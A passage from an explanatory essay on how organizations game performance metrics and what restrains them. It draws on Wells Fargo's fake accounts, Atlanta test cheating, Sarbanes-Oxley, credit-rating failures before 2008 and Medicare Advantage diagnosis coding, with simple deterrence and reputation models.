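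The bank added more metrics to protect quality, and staff gamed those too. At one point a new account earned sales credit only if it held $100, so employees moved money into it from the customer's other accounts, a practice known as simulated funding. The bank also surveyed customers by phone, and employees entered false numbers to keep unhappy customers out of the survey. At one branch, this led to the deletion of at least 192 numbers.

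Growth targets made the problem worse each year. Each target was set above the previous year's sales, which included accounts that customers never used, so staff had to open even more accounts to meet it.

### How managers contained the warnings

Wells Fargo's internal investigators counted 63 cases of sales gaming in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004. One investigator called the problem a "growing plague". Wells Fargo later admitted in a settlement that the top managers of its retail bank had known of the practices since 2002, according to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Criminal and Civil Investigations*. Carrie Tolstedt, who became head of the retail bank in 2007, wrote in 2004 that paying bankers for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble".

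Managers responded with training and dismissals. By 2013 the bank was firing about 1% of its retail workforce each year for breaking sales rules. That figure included only people who had been caught, and a different 1% left each year. John Stumpf, the chief executive, still took the figure as good news, because it suggested to him that 99% were behaving properly.

Dismissal was also a weak deterrent because employees feared losing their jobs if they missed the quota. Suppose an honest banker who misses the quota has a 10% chance of being fired, and one who cheats to meet it has a 2% chance. Cheating is then safer. The bank could change this by catching more than five times as many cheats, or by setting a quota that honest bankers could meet.

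The board heard little of this, and until 2014 no report to it listed sales practices as a noteworthy risk. In February 2015 the bank's auditors rated the relevant controls effective, and managers lowered the risk rating from high to medium.

In May 2015, after the Los Angeles city attorney had sued the bank, the board's risk committee asked how many employees had been dismissed. Tolstedt's team told it about 230 dismissals, all from one investigation that had looked only at extreme cases, such as employees who changed 50 phone numbers in three months. The bank's head of internal investigations had already supplied the full figures for the retail bank: 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. A draft of the presentation had included the 1% figure, but someone deleted it during a conference call. The people on the call whom the lawyers interviewed all said they couldn't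 remember why.

One board committee received accurate figures for 2014 and 2015 a year later. The directors say they learned the total for 2011 to early 2016, about 5,300, only when regulators announced their settlement in September 2016. The directors were judging their own conduct, so their account may be too kind to the board, and Tolstedt declined to be interviewed for it. But the emails quoted in it support the main point that the people responsible for the targets also controlled what the board knew about them.

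### How many accounts were fake

In 2017 an outside firm finished reviewing 165 million accounts opened since January 2009 and identified about 3.5 million (2.1%) as potentially unauthorized. Wells Fargo (2017) said the figure probably included some genuine accounts, because the firm relied on patterns of use, and customers may open accounts they never use. But the review didn't cover 2002 to 2008 and wasn't designed to count products that customers had accepted under pressure.

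About 190,000 of the accounts incurred fees, and the bank refunded roughly $6 million, or $32 per account. The gaming hardly changed the company-wide metric, since removing every account that never received a real deposit would have lowered products per household by at most 0.02. But it lasted at least 14 years and involved misusing the personal details of a great many customers.

Claudia Russ Anderson, the retail bank's former risk officer, has argued that Wells Fargo was no worse than its rivals. In American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, she points out that 5,300 dismissals across 6,000 branches over five years is less than one per branch per year. Her arithmetic is correct, but the figure again counts only the people the bank caught, and executives had taken steps that kept it down.

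### The sanctions

| When | Sanction | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | $185 million in penalties | The bank |
| September 2016 to April 2017 | The board canceled or took back more than $180 million in pay | Senior executives |
| February 2018 to June 2025 | The Federal Reserve capped the bank's assets at $1.95 trillion | The bank |
| 2018 | $480 million to investors and $575 million to the states | The bank |
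| 2020 | $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil investigations | The bank |
| 2020 to 2025 | More than $43 million in regulatory penalties | Former executives |
| 2023 | Three years' probation and a $100,000 fine | Carrie Tolstedt |

The first penalty, $185 million, was small for Wells Fargo, equal to about three days' profit at the bank's 2025 rate. Yet it led to the most important reform. Regional managers had complained for years that the targets encouraged bad behavior, but Tolstedt and other senior managers had resisted changing them. Five days after regulators announced the penalty, the bank said it would abolish product sales goals in its branches (Fortune, 2016). The new pay plan relied more on customer service and on the results of whole branches.

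The bank's data suggest that the gaming peaked well before the fine. Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, when the *Los Angeles Times* published its main exposé, then fell to 958 in early 2016. The share of new accounts in which customers deposited money dropped from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then rose above 95% in 2016. The bank slowed the growth of its targets in 2013 and began monitoring staff more closely, so the data can't separate the effect of slower target growth from that of closer monitoring. The fine can't explain an improvement that came before it, although fear of a fine may have helped after the city attorney sued.

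There is good evidence that the bank punished junior staff first. It dismissed thousands of people between 2011 and 2015, but only nine employees above the rank of branch manager were dismissed or resigned over sales misconduct in that period. The directors fired four senior managers in February 2017.

The top executives eventually lost a lot of money. Stumpf forfeited or repaid about $69 million in pay and later paid a penalty of $17.5 million. Tolstedt lost about $66 million in stock awards and options and paid the main banking regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another $17 million. Both are banned from banking.

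The cases against other executives largely collapsed. In January 2025 the OCC imposed penalties totaling $18.5 million on Russ Anderson and two former auditors. The OCC (2025) settled with the auditors that April for $100,000 and $50,000, and later settled with Russ Anderson without a payment. The retired judge who had heard the cases told American Banker that dismissed branch employees would probably find the fines "laughable". The judge guessed that the agency expected to lose on appeal.

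Tolstedt was the only executive to face criminal charges. She pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination, over a memo that hid the number of dismissals from the regulator. Prosecutors asked for a year in prison as a warning to other executives. Banking Dive reports that the judge chose probation with six months of home confinement, objecting to having one defendant "bear the weight of this entire scandal". The judge thought holding more people accountable would be a better deterrent.

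### Seven years without growth

No bank had faced a cap on its growth before Wells Fargo, according to *Wells Fargo let out of the doghouse as Fed lifts restrictions* (Sweet, 2025). A fine is a known cost, and management can move on once the bank has paid it. The cap cost Wells Fargo more every year, and the bank could end it only by satisfying the Federal Reserve that its controls had improved.

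*Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*, an analysis in the trade publication Risk.net, compares banks' assets at the end of 2017 and in early 2025. Wells Fargo hardly grew, while the other large American banks grew by between 18.5% and 141.8%. If it had matched the slowest of them, it would have had about $360 billion more in assets. Some of the gap may reflect other problems at the bank, but the cap on its assets ruled out any sustained growth. By the end of 2025, six months after the cap ended, its assets had reached $2.08 trillion.

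The bank's record under the cap was poor in other ways. In 2022 the consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, ordered it to pay $3.7 billion for failings that affected more than 16 million accounts, including wrongful foreclosures, illegal car repossessions and surprise overdraft fees. The regulator's director called the bank a "repeat offender". Most of these failings were unlike the fake accounts, so they don't show that the old gaming had returned, but they suggest that controls across the bank were still weak, or had been until recently.

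The Federal Reserve ended the last part of its 2018 order against Wells Fargo in March 2026, and National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* reports that all 12 enforcement actions against the bank from the 2010s are now closed. Only a 2024 agreement on money-laundering controls remains. Regulators closed seven of the orders in less than five months of 2025, under a new administration. The bank may have finished the work the orders required, or regulators may have become more lenient, and we can't tell which from the closures alone.

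Sales pressure may be returning at Wells Fargo. Starling Insights' *Wells Fargo Employees Raise Sales Pressure Concerns* (2025) describes a report by the Committee for Better Banks, a group that speaks for bank workers. Employees told the group that individual sales targets, now called "outcomes", were still central to how managers judged them. The group has an interest in the dispute, and its report is about pressure rather than fake accounts, though similar pressure preceded the fake accounts in the original scandal.

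### The Atlanta cheating trial

The Atlanta school district punished cheating much more harshly than Wells Fargo's regulators did. Its superintendent, Beverly Hall, had won national praise for rising test scores and warned principals that they would lose their jobs if they missed their targets. In 2011, investigators appointed by Georgia's governor reported cheating at 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They named 178 teachers and principals, 82 of whom confessed. Many had erased pupils' wrong answers and filled in the right ones.

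In 2013 a grand jury indicted 35 people, including Hall, under a racketeering law better known for its use against organized crime. Twenty-one pleaded guilty. Hall and one other defendant died before a verdict. The other 12 went on trial, and in April 2015 the jury convicted 11 of racketeering and acquitted one. The judge sentenced three administrators to seven years in prison, but reduced their sentences to three years a few weeks later.

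About one in five of the people the investigators named was convicted. The defendants included senior administrators as well as classroom teachers, but the officials who designed the testing system faced no charges. Atlanta's teachers had much less say over that system than Wells Fargo's executives had over the bank's quotas.

The cheating had largely stopped long before the trial. In 2010 the state sent monitors into suspected schools and tightened its control of answer sheets, and scores at many of those schools fell sharply. Georgia also screened answer sheets for unusual numbers of erasures. It replaced the test in 2014–15, and pupils increasingly took the new one on computers, which left no paper answers to alter. The state still rated schools partly on scores, which gave teachers a reason to drill pupils for the test.

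The trial may have deterred teachers elsewhere from cheating. To find out, a researcher would need to compare cheating rates in other districts before and after the verdict, and account for the tighter security that many were also introducing.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the move to lawful gaming

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 allows a broader test of reform, because it applied to almost every company listed in the United States. Congress passed it after huge accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Chief executives must now personally certify their company's accounts, and can go to prison for up to 20 years if they knowingly certify false ones. Companies must also assess their internal controls against false figures, and larger companies must have an outside auditor check those controls.

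Susan Scholz, in a 2008 study for the US Treasury, counted 90 corrections of published accounts by companies in 1997 and 1,577 in 2006. This rise doesn't by itself show that the law failed, because the law also made people look harder for errors, and part of the rise was better detection, as with English police records. The number of corrections fell steeply over the next few years, which would make sense if companies had first cleared up old errors and then made fewer new ones.

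In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys looked for gaming that companies hadn't admitted. They separated two ways of raising reported profit. A company can use accounting judgments, such as assuming that more customers will pay their debts, or it can change what it does, for example by cutting research or producing more goods than it can sell.

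Overproduction raises reported profit because accountants spread a factory's fixed costs over everything it makes. Suppose the fixed costs are $1 million and the company sells 10,000 units. If it makes exactly 10,000, the whole $1 million counts against this year's profit. If it makes 12,500, each unit carries only $80 of fixed costs, so $800,000 counts against this year's profit and the other $200,000 is recorded as part of the value of unsold goods. Reported profit is $200,000 higher, minus the cost of storing the extra units.

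Cohen, Dey and Lys found that gaming through accounting judgments increased until 2002 and then declined, while gaming through real business decisions declined until 2002 and then increased. The timing suggests that companies replaced one with the other, although the frauds had also made investors and auditors more suspicious of accounting judgments. Gaming through business decisions may be worse for shareholders, since an optimistic estimate changes only the accounts while a canceled research project is a real loss. It's also usually legal, so the threat of prison doesn't deter it.

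Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) provides cleaner evidence on the audit of internal controls. The requirement at first applied only to companies whose publicly traded shares were worth at least $75 million, so Iliev could compare similar companies on either side of the threshold. Those subject to the audit reported profits more cautiously but bore substantial costs, and on balance the rule reduced the market value of small companies. Some companies gamed the threshold by keeping the value of their traded shares just under $75 million to avoid the rule.

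### Companies that offend again

Penalties do not reliably stop companies from offending again. In 2011 the *New York Times* searched 15 years of cases and found that 19 Wall Street firms had broken fraud laws they had promised regulators not to break, in at least 51 cases altogether. A decade later Lisa Monaco, then the second-highest official at the Justice Department, said that 10% to 20% of its significant recent criminal settlements with companies involved repeat offenders.

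These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often such companies would offend anyway. Suppose a bank has 20 divisions, each with a 5% chance of a serious violation in a given decade. The chance that at least one division offends is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Even if a penalty completely reformed the guilty division, the other 19 would still give the bank a 62% chance of offending in the next decade. Repeat offending by a very large company is therefore weak evidence that penalties failed in the divisions that were punished, and better evidence that they didn't reform the rest of the company, as Wells Fargo's later problems with mortgages and car loans suggest.

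### Fining the company or punishing the manager

Shareholders pay most of a company's fine, and few of them knew about the gaming. Deterrence depends on what the person deciding whether to game the metric stands to lose, and a manager may have collected several years of bonuses and left before the company is fined. This is the main argument for holding individuals personally liable.

A natural experiment from nineteenth-century New England supports the idea that bankers are more careful when their own wealth is at stake. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. Bankers who married after such a law had less to lose if their bank failed than those who married earlier. Banks run by the better-protected men borrowed more, broke lending rules more often, and lost more capital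 in the depression of the 1870s. However, the study is mostly about risk-taking rather than gaming, and the banks were so small by modern standards that a manager could hardly claim not to know what the staff were doing.

People caught committing accounting fraud already face severe penalties. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) traced more than 2,000 people whom American regulators held responsible for misstated accounts between 1978 and 2006. They found that 93% lost their jobs and 28% faced criminal penalties. But if only a third of frauds come to light, as Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated, a guilty manager's chance of losing their job over it is at most about 31%. Detecting more frauds would probably do more to reduce fraud than making the penalties harsher.

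Personal liability also gives managers a stronger reason to hide what they know. Tolstedt's crime was concealing the number of dismissals, and a manager who expects prison for the gaming itself has even more to gain by hiding it. Regulators partly offset this by treating those who confess early more leniently, as the European Commission did with Daimler.

In *What Works?* (2016), Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues reviewed the research on deterring corporate crime and found little consistent evidence that punishment alone reduces it. Combining measures worked better, especially regular inspections with help in complying and penalties for those who refused. Most of the studies covered problems like pollution and workplace safety, where an inspector can measure the result. When a sales quota pushes staff to sell people things they don't need, an inspector would first have to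 decide which sales were bad.

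## When does the wish to keep a good reputation restrain an organization?

A customer who feels cheated can buy from someone else next time without having to prove that the seller broke a rule. The fear of losing customers can therefore restrain lawful gaming as well as fraud, without inspectors or courts. When regulators catch a company misleading investors, it usually loses far more from the damage to its reputation than from fines. Yet before the financial crisis of 2008, the leading credit rating agencies, whose business depends on a reputation for accuracy, gave their top grade to many mortgage securities that they later cut to junk.

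### How future profit can keep a firm honest

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) argued that firms keep their promises to customers because cheating would cost them more in future profit than it would bring in, which is also why they pay subjective bonuses.

A simple version of the argument compares two firms. The honest one earns a profit of π every year. The other games its metric and earns π + g a year, but each year it has a probability q of being exposed, which ends the business. Both firms value £1 of next year's profit at δ pounds today, where δ, the discount factor, is lower for people who are impatient or expect to leave soon.

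The honest firm is worth π / (1 − δ). The gaming firm earns π + g this year and has a 1 − q chance of being in the same position next year, so its value *V* satisfies

*V* = π + g + δ(1 − q)*V*

which gives *V* = (π + g) / (1 − δ + δq). Honesty pays when the honest firm is worth at least as much, which simplifies to

g/π ≤ δq / (1 − δ)

This is the deterrence condition in another form. The penalty is the loss of all the firm's future profit, worth δπ / (1 − δ) today, and q is the probability of that loss.

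| Who decides | δ | q | Honesty pays if gaming adds no more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient owner whose gaming would be fairly easy to spot | 0.95 | 0.1 | 1.9 times honest profit |
| The same owner, with well-hidden gaming | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.19 times honest profit |
| A manager who will soon leave | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.23 times honest profit |

If honest profit is £1 million a year, the patient owner in the first row would turn down an extra £1.8 million a year from gaming. The manager in the last row would accept an extra £250,000, although both face the same chance of exposure.

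In Klein and Leffler's model, if competition pushes profit down to nothing, a firm has no future profit to lose and no reason to resist cheating. They conclude that customers will generally have to pay more than the perfectly competitive price to keep firms honest. They add that a firm's spending on advertising is a sign that it will probably perform well, since it couldn't recover that money after ruining its name.

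*Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (Kreps, 1990) suggested that attaching a reputation to the firm's name, which can be sold, gives even an owner about to retire a reason not to cheat. For example, an owner might buy a respected name for £5 million and plan to sell it at the same price a year later. If buyers of the name would find out about any abuse, cheating customers for a gain of £1 million would destroy an asset worth £5 million.

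Salaried managers can't sell the firm's name when they leave, so they have less reason than its owners to protect it. The Wells Fargo staff who opened false accounts, for instance, were risking a reputation that belonged to the shareholders.

### How much a damaged reputation costs

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examines all 585 cases that federal authorities brought between 1978 and 2002 against American companies for misstating their accounts. On average, these companies lost 38% of their market value when the news came out.

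Only part of that fall comes from reputation. Some of it reflects the fines and lawsuit settlements that investors expect, and some merely corrects a share price that false accounts had inflated. Karpoff and colleagues subtracted both and treated the remainder as lost reputation:

reputational loss = fall in market value − fines − settlements − correction of the false figures

In their example of the correction, a company has assets of $100 million, and investors value it at 1.5 times its assets, or $150 million. Managers overstate the assets by $10 million, which raises the company's value to $165 million. Suppose the value drops to $120 million when the truth comes out, a fall of $45 million. Of that, $15 million only reverses the deception and $4 million reflects penalties the company pays. The remaining $26 million is the reputational loss.

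The 384 companies with enough data lost a total of $152.5 billion in value. Legal penalties explained 9% of the loss and the correction of inflated values explained 25%, which left 67% as lost reputation. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar plus another $3.08, of which only $0.36 was for legal penalties.

The remainder includes more than lost trust, because Karpoff and colleagues deliberately count the cost of new controls and of managers' time spent on the investigation as part of the reputational loss. But they probably overestimated the correction by including large write-offs that had nothing to do with the deception, which would make their figure for reputation too low.

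More importantly, the study covers only companies that the authorities caught. If ordinary scrutiny exposes about a third of frauds, as Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated, the expected extra loss is about $1 for each dollar of inflation, not $3. Managers who sell their shares before the fraud comes to light may also avoid most of the loss.

### Why outsiders' losses hardly count

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) uses announcements by Britain's financial regulator to measure reputational damage more cleanly than American cases allow. In the United States, news of misconduct often emerges over several years, so researchers have to add up many movements in the share price. The British regulator used to announce nothing until it had finished a case, and then published the offense and the penalty together. Shareholder lawsuits were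 also almost unknown in Britain.

The study began with 341 cases from 2001 to 2011. It excluded those that involved individuals or unlisted firms, and those where news had leaked or the size of the penalty was unclear, which left 40. For each, it compared the firm's share price over three days with the price predicted from movements in the whole market.

| Share of the firm's market value | Victims were customers or investors (26 cases) | Victims were outsiders (14 cases) |
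|---|---|---|
| Change in share price | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fines and compensation | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None detectable |

Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss averaged 1.41% of market value, about nine times the average fine, or about five times the fine and compensation together. The losses are much smaller than in the American study, which is unsurprising given that many of the British offenses were fairly minor, such as a misleading advertisement, and that about half of the 384 American companies failed or left the stock market during their cases.

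Forty cases is a small sample. When Armour and colleagues added 40 of the less clean cases they had excluded, the average fall in share price shrank from 1.68% to 0.92% and was no longer statistically significant on one of their two tests. They also cite a larger study of corporate lawsuits that found smaller reputational losses, though that study may have included less serious misconduct.

The two columns of the table differ because a saver who learns that a bank sold people unsuitable policies has reason to distrust its next offer, while one who learns that it neglected its checks on money laundering has no reason to expect worse treatment and will probably stay.

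Pollution follows the same pattern. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found that when firms committed environmental violations, expected legal penalties mostly explained the fall in their share prices, and the reputational loss was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the researchers' earlier work on fraud, where the victims did business with the firm, reputational loss made up more than 90% of the penalty. Some customers boycott polluters, but evidently too few to measurably affect share prices.

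Armour and colleagues conclude in a column for VoxEU that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are outsiders. People who breathed the exhaust from Volkswagen's diesels, for example, couldn't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere unless they were its customers.

### Who paid for credit ratings

A credit rating is a proxy for how likely a borrower is to repay. Investments with the highest grade, AAA, historically had an expected loss of less than 0.05%. Anything below "investment grade" is informally called junk. Three American companies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issue about 98% of all ratings, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011).

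The seller of a security paid for its rating. Senator Carl Levin, who led the Senate investigation, compared this to a team paying the referee's salary (Levin (2010), in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*). The agencies told Congress that they could manage the conflict of interest. A respectable argument supported them. A rating that investors don't believe is worth nothing to a seller, so an agency that sold false ratings should eventually have lost its business.

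But an honest agency could lose business long before that happened, because a bank that found one agency strict could take its next deal to another. The three agencies' combined annual revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, and most of the increase came from rating complex securities for Wall Street banks. The customers who paid the agencies gained from high ratings. Investors, who lost when a rating was too high, were in much the same position as the outsiders in the British study.

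### How banks built securities to suit the rating

A mortgage security starts with a pool of home loans. The bank divides the income from the pool into slices called tranches and pays them in order, starting at the top. In a pool of $100 million, the top tranche might be $80 million, the middle one $15 million and the bottom one $5 million. If the loans lose $10 million, the loss destroys the bottom tranche and a third of the middle one, but the top tranche loses nothing.

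The rating agencies used statistical models to predict how many borrowers would default and how much protection the top tranche needed to earn a AAA rating. This gave banks a reason to look for loans that were riskier than the models showed. In January 2007 S&P was rating a Goldman Sachs security built from the loans of Fremont, a lender whose borrowers were known for falling behind on payments. An analyst asked colleagues whether the loans needed special treatment. One said no, and another asked only whether the borrowers' credit scores were up to date. Goldman could therefore use Fremont's loans without adding protection for the lender's bad record. Moody's and S&P gave AAA ratings to five tranches of securities backed by Fremont loans, and all five were rated junk by 2010.

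Levin also describes tactics that relied less on the rating model. Bankers substituted worse assets at the last minute, and some pressed the agencies to take uncooperative analysts off their deals. When a UBS banker wouldn't cooperate with S&P's analysts in early 2007, one of the analysts wrote that the deals were likely to do badly. S&P and Moody's still gave AAA ratings to the top four tranches of the UBS security that April, then downgraded it six months later.

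The models were also out of date. They relied on experience with traditional mortgages, and the agencies had little data on the riskier kinds that had become common. In July 2006 S&P changed its model to require 40% more protection for BBB-rated tranches of subprime securities, which are backed by loans to people with weak credit. Moody's made a similar change, but neither agency applied its new model to securities it had already rated. Downgrades would have angered the banks and the investors. An S&P employee complained that an improved model could have come out months earlier if staff hadn't had to "massage" the numbers "to preserve market share".

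Some of the people involved expected to have moved on before the loans failed. When a witness questioned the terms of one deal, the banker replied "IBG-YBG", meaning "I'll be gone, you'll be gone". In the repeated-dealing model, this banker has a very low δ.

### Turning middle tranches into AAA

Middle tranches were harder to sell than top ones. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress created to investigate the crisis, banks solved this problem with collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). To create a CDO, a bank bought middle tranches from many pools, combined them and divided the income into new tranches. The agencies then rated much of the CDO AAA.

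This is reasonable if the pools fail for separate reasons, since a few bad pools among a hundred would hurt only the CDO's lower tranches. But if house prices fall across the country, every pool may lose money at once. In the example above, a loss of $20 million wipes out a pool's bottom and middle tranches. If every pool has that loss, the original AAA tranches still pay in full, but a CDO made from the middle tranches pays nothing, even on its AAA tranche.

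Real CDOs were badly exposed to this risk. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that about 70% of the securities in a typical CDO of this kind were backed by home loans, and another 19% were tranches of other CDOs backed by housing. About three-quarters of the mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006. They also found that agencies were more likely to downgrade a tranche that only one of them had rated, which would make sense if some banks had asked several agencies for an opinion and used the most generous.

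### How wrong the top ratings were

In July 2007 Moody's and S&P downgraded hundreds of subprime securities within days of each other, and thousands more downgrades followed. By February 2010, 93% of the AAA subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 had fallen to junk, as had 91% of those issued in 2007.

A downgrade is only a new forecast, so these figures may make the ratings look worse than they were. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, used data on more than 143,000 mortgage securities without government backing to measure what investors actually lost. Securities rated AAA had lost an average of only 2.3% by the end of 2013, and the subprime ones among them did particularly well. They argue that the AAA ratings of ordinary mortgage securities were only modestly wrong, and they doubt that such losses can explain a worldwide recession.

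An average loss of 2.3% is still about 46 times the 0.05% that investors had reason to expect from an AAA security. The study also leaves out CDOs, and Ospina and Uhlig acknowledge that other researchers agree CDO losses were large. Both findings can be true because, as in the tranche example, a fall in house prices can spare the top of each pool and still ruin a CDO built from the middle tranches. The case against the agencies is therefore much stronger for CDOs than for the simpler securities.

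### Several checks that used one number

Many institutions had their own reasons to avoid bad mortgage securities. Pension funds didn't want to lose their members' savings, banks didn't want to fail, and regulators didn't want to rescue them. In theory, a security had to satisfy all of these institutions.

In practice they all used the same ratings. Many investors relied on the agencies because they found the securities too complex to analyze. Some pension funds could not hold anything below investment grade. Regulators based a bank's capital requirement partly on the ratings of its investments. According to the Senate subcommittee, insurers, mutual funds and money market funds also faced restrictions based on ratings.

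Suppose four institutions each fail to detect one bad security in five. If their checks are independent, all four will miss the same bad security with a probability of 0.2^4, or 0.16%. If they all rely on the same rating, and that rating is wrong about one bad security in five, they will all miss it 20% of the time, which is 125 times as often. Adding a fifth institution that relied on the same rating would not help.

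Gaming a metric is also more profitable when many people rely on it. A bank that had to satisfy four separate analyses would need to find a weakness in each, but one inflated rating let it sell to every buyer. The Senate subcommittee found that rules restricting some institutions to investment-grade securities encouraged banks and investors to seek top ratings and encouraged agencies to supply them.

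Ospina and Uhlig cite a study of insurers and mutual funds in which some investors treated some AAA securities as riskier than others. Those investors could protect themselves by avoiding the riskier ones, but less careful institutions still bought them.

Courts and regulators couldn't easily examine the ratings either. A court dropped S&P and Moody's from a lawsuit over the UBS security because the law didn't let investors sue them even for reckless ratings. A statute also barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from evaluating the agencies' models. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Dodd-Frank Act, a major financial reform passed in 2010, had done little to change the arrangement in which sellers pay for ratings. The Senate investigators wanted the commission to rank agencies by accuracy, which would have given the agencies a reason to compete on it.

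### Victims who can see, leave and remember

An organization's reputation restrains it only if the people it harms can notice the harm. In the model, how easily they can notice it sets q, the chance of exposure. Bad mortgages were hard to notice while house prices were rising, because a borrower who couldn't keep up the payments could often take out a new loan. The losses appeared only when prices stopped rising, after the agencies had collected several years of fees.

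Victims must also be able to leave. The basic model assumes that exposure ends the business, but many organizations keep most of their customers after a scandal. If exposure costs a firm only a share *s* of its future profit, the limit on g/π shrinks in proportion:

g/π ≤ *s*δq / (1 − δ)

With δ at 0.95 and q at 0.1, a firm that would lose all its profit stays honest unless gaming adds more than 1.9 times its honest profit. If it would lose only a fifth of its profit, the limit falls to 0.38 times. An investor who distrusted all three rating agencies had almost no alternative, and might still need their ratings to comply with the law. Someone calling an English ambulance had even less choice, so star ratings could embarrass a slow service but couldn't send its callers elsewhere.

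The last requirement is that people remember. If all of a firm's customers leave but return after three years, the firm loses three years of profit, worth about 2.7π today, instead of all its future profit, worth 19π. The limit then falls from 1.9 to about 0.27.

The effects of these weaknesses multiply. If a firm has a one in ten chance of exposure each year, and exposure would cut its profit by a fifth for three years, it gains from gaming whenever gaming adds more than about 5% to the profit it would earn honestly.

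## Why is so much gaming legal and tolerated?

Audits, penalties and the fear of losing customers do little to restrain an organization whose gaming breaks no rule and benefits its customers. Many private insurers in Medicare, the American government's health program for older people, are in this position. By 2025, 55% of those eligible had chosen a private plan under a scheme called Medicare Advantage. The government pays insurers more for sicker members, and judges how sick they are largely from diagnoses that the insurers submit. Insurers record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare would for similar people. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, projects in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that this will add $22 billion to federal payments in 2026.

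### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

For each member, Medicare pays the insurer a base rate multiplied by a risk score. The base rate depends mostly on the insurer's bid, its estimate of the cost of covering someone with average needs. The risk score is 1.0 for a person with average expected costs in traditional Medicare and higher for someone likely to cost more.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, starts the score with facts such as the member's age and sex. It then sorts the previous year's diagnoses into groups of conditions that cost similar amounts to treat, and adds a fixed amount for each group. If the records show several grades of one illness, CMS counts only the most severe.

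MedPAC gives the example of an 80-year-old man in 2022. The insurer received $6,726 a year based on his age and sex, plus $1,284 for a diagnosis of diabetes without complications, a total of $8,010. If his records also showed vascular disease, the insurer received another $3,620, an increase of 45%.

Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors for each procedure, so they have little reason to list every condition. Private insurers have a strong reason to do so because added diagnoses can raise their payments. They search old claims and prescriptions for signs of unrecorded illness, send staff to assess members at home, and pay some doctors for each diagnosis they submit. They also review medical charts, sometimes with AI tools. KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* finds that diagnoses added in this way raise the payment for one in six members.

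Since 2010 the law has required CMS to reduce private plans' risk scores to offset the extra coding. The minimum cut has been about 5.9% since 2018, and CMS has never used its power to cut more. If an insurer would receive $1,000 for a member under traditional Medicare's coding habits, and fuller coding raises the score by 10%, the payment after the cut is

$1,000 × 1.10 × (1 − 0.059) = $1,035

MedPAC projects that coding will raise the average score by slightly more than 10% in 2026. That would leave insurers about 4% ahead after the cut, which is the $22 billion.

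### The larger part of the extra cost

In total, MedPAC expects Medicare to spend $76 billion more on private plans' members in 2026 than the same people would cost in traditional Medicare. Most of this, $57 billion, comes from what MedPAC calls favorable selection. Two men of the same age with the same diagnoses have the same risk score, but one may dislike seeing doctors and cost much less than his score predicts. People like him are more likely to join private plans. Insurers can encourage this through the benefits they offer, but it would happen to some extent even if they recorded every diagnosis exactly as traditional Medicare does. (The two effects add up to more than $76 billion because, without them, private plans would cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare.)

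Insurers differ widely in how heavily they code. Among the ten largest in 2024, scores ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare's level to about 20% above it. Heavy coders can attract more members, because a higher score gives an insurer more money for extras such as dental care. MedPAC illustrates this with three plans that cover identical people at a cost of $900 a month each. A plan with an ordinary quality rating and a risk score of 0.97 can offer extra benefits worth $15 a month. If it raises its score to 1.03 by coding more, it can offer $52. A plan with the top quality rating and a score of 0.97 can offer $49, so in this example heavier coding adds slightly more than the top rating does. MedPAC commissioner Scott Sarran told a meeting that the system creates "irresistible incentives to play the game", according to HMP Global Learning Network.

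### Accurate records can still raise the bill

Some of the extra diagnoses are correct, and doctors in traditional Medicare didn't record them. But even accurate coding leads to overpayment, because CMS sets the value of each diagnosis from traditional Medicare's incomplete records.

Consider 100 people who cost $10,000 each, except that ten of them have an illness that costs another $5,000. The true total is $1,050,000. Doctors in traditional Medicare record the illness in only five of the ten. The other five raise the average cost of the 95 people without a recorded illness to $10,263, so the payment formula gives $10,263 for a person without the diagnosis and $15,000 for a person with it. A private insurer that covers the same 100 people and correctly records all ten cases receives

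90 × $10,263 + 10 × $15,000 ≈ $1,073,700

It is overpaid by about 2.3%, although every diagnosis is true.

The amount of extra coding is disputed. MedPAC assumes that people are equally sick if they match on age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (the program for people on low incomes) and whether they live in an institution. If private plans' members were actually sicker, MedPAC would mistake some of their illness for extra coding. It cites a 2025 study by Oseran and colleagues, who checked medical records and laboratory results. They found that obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans, but diabetes was.

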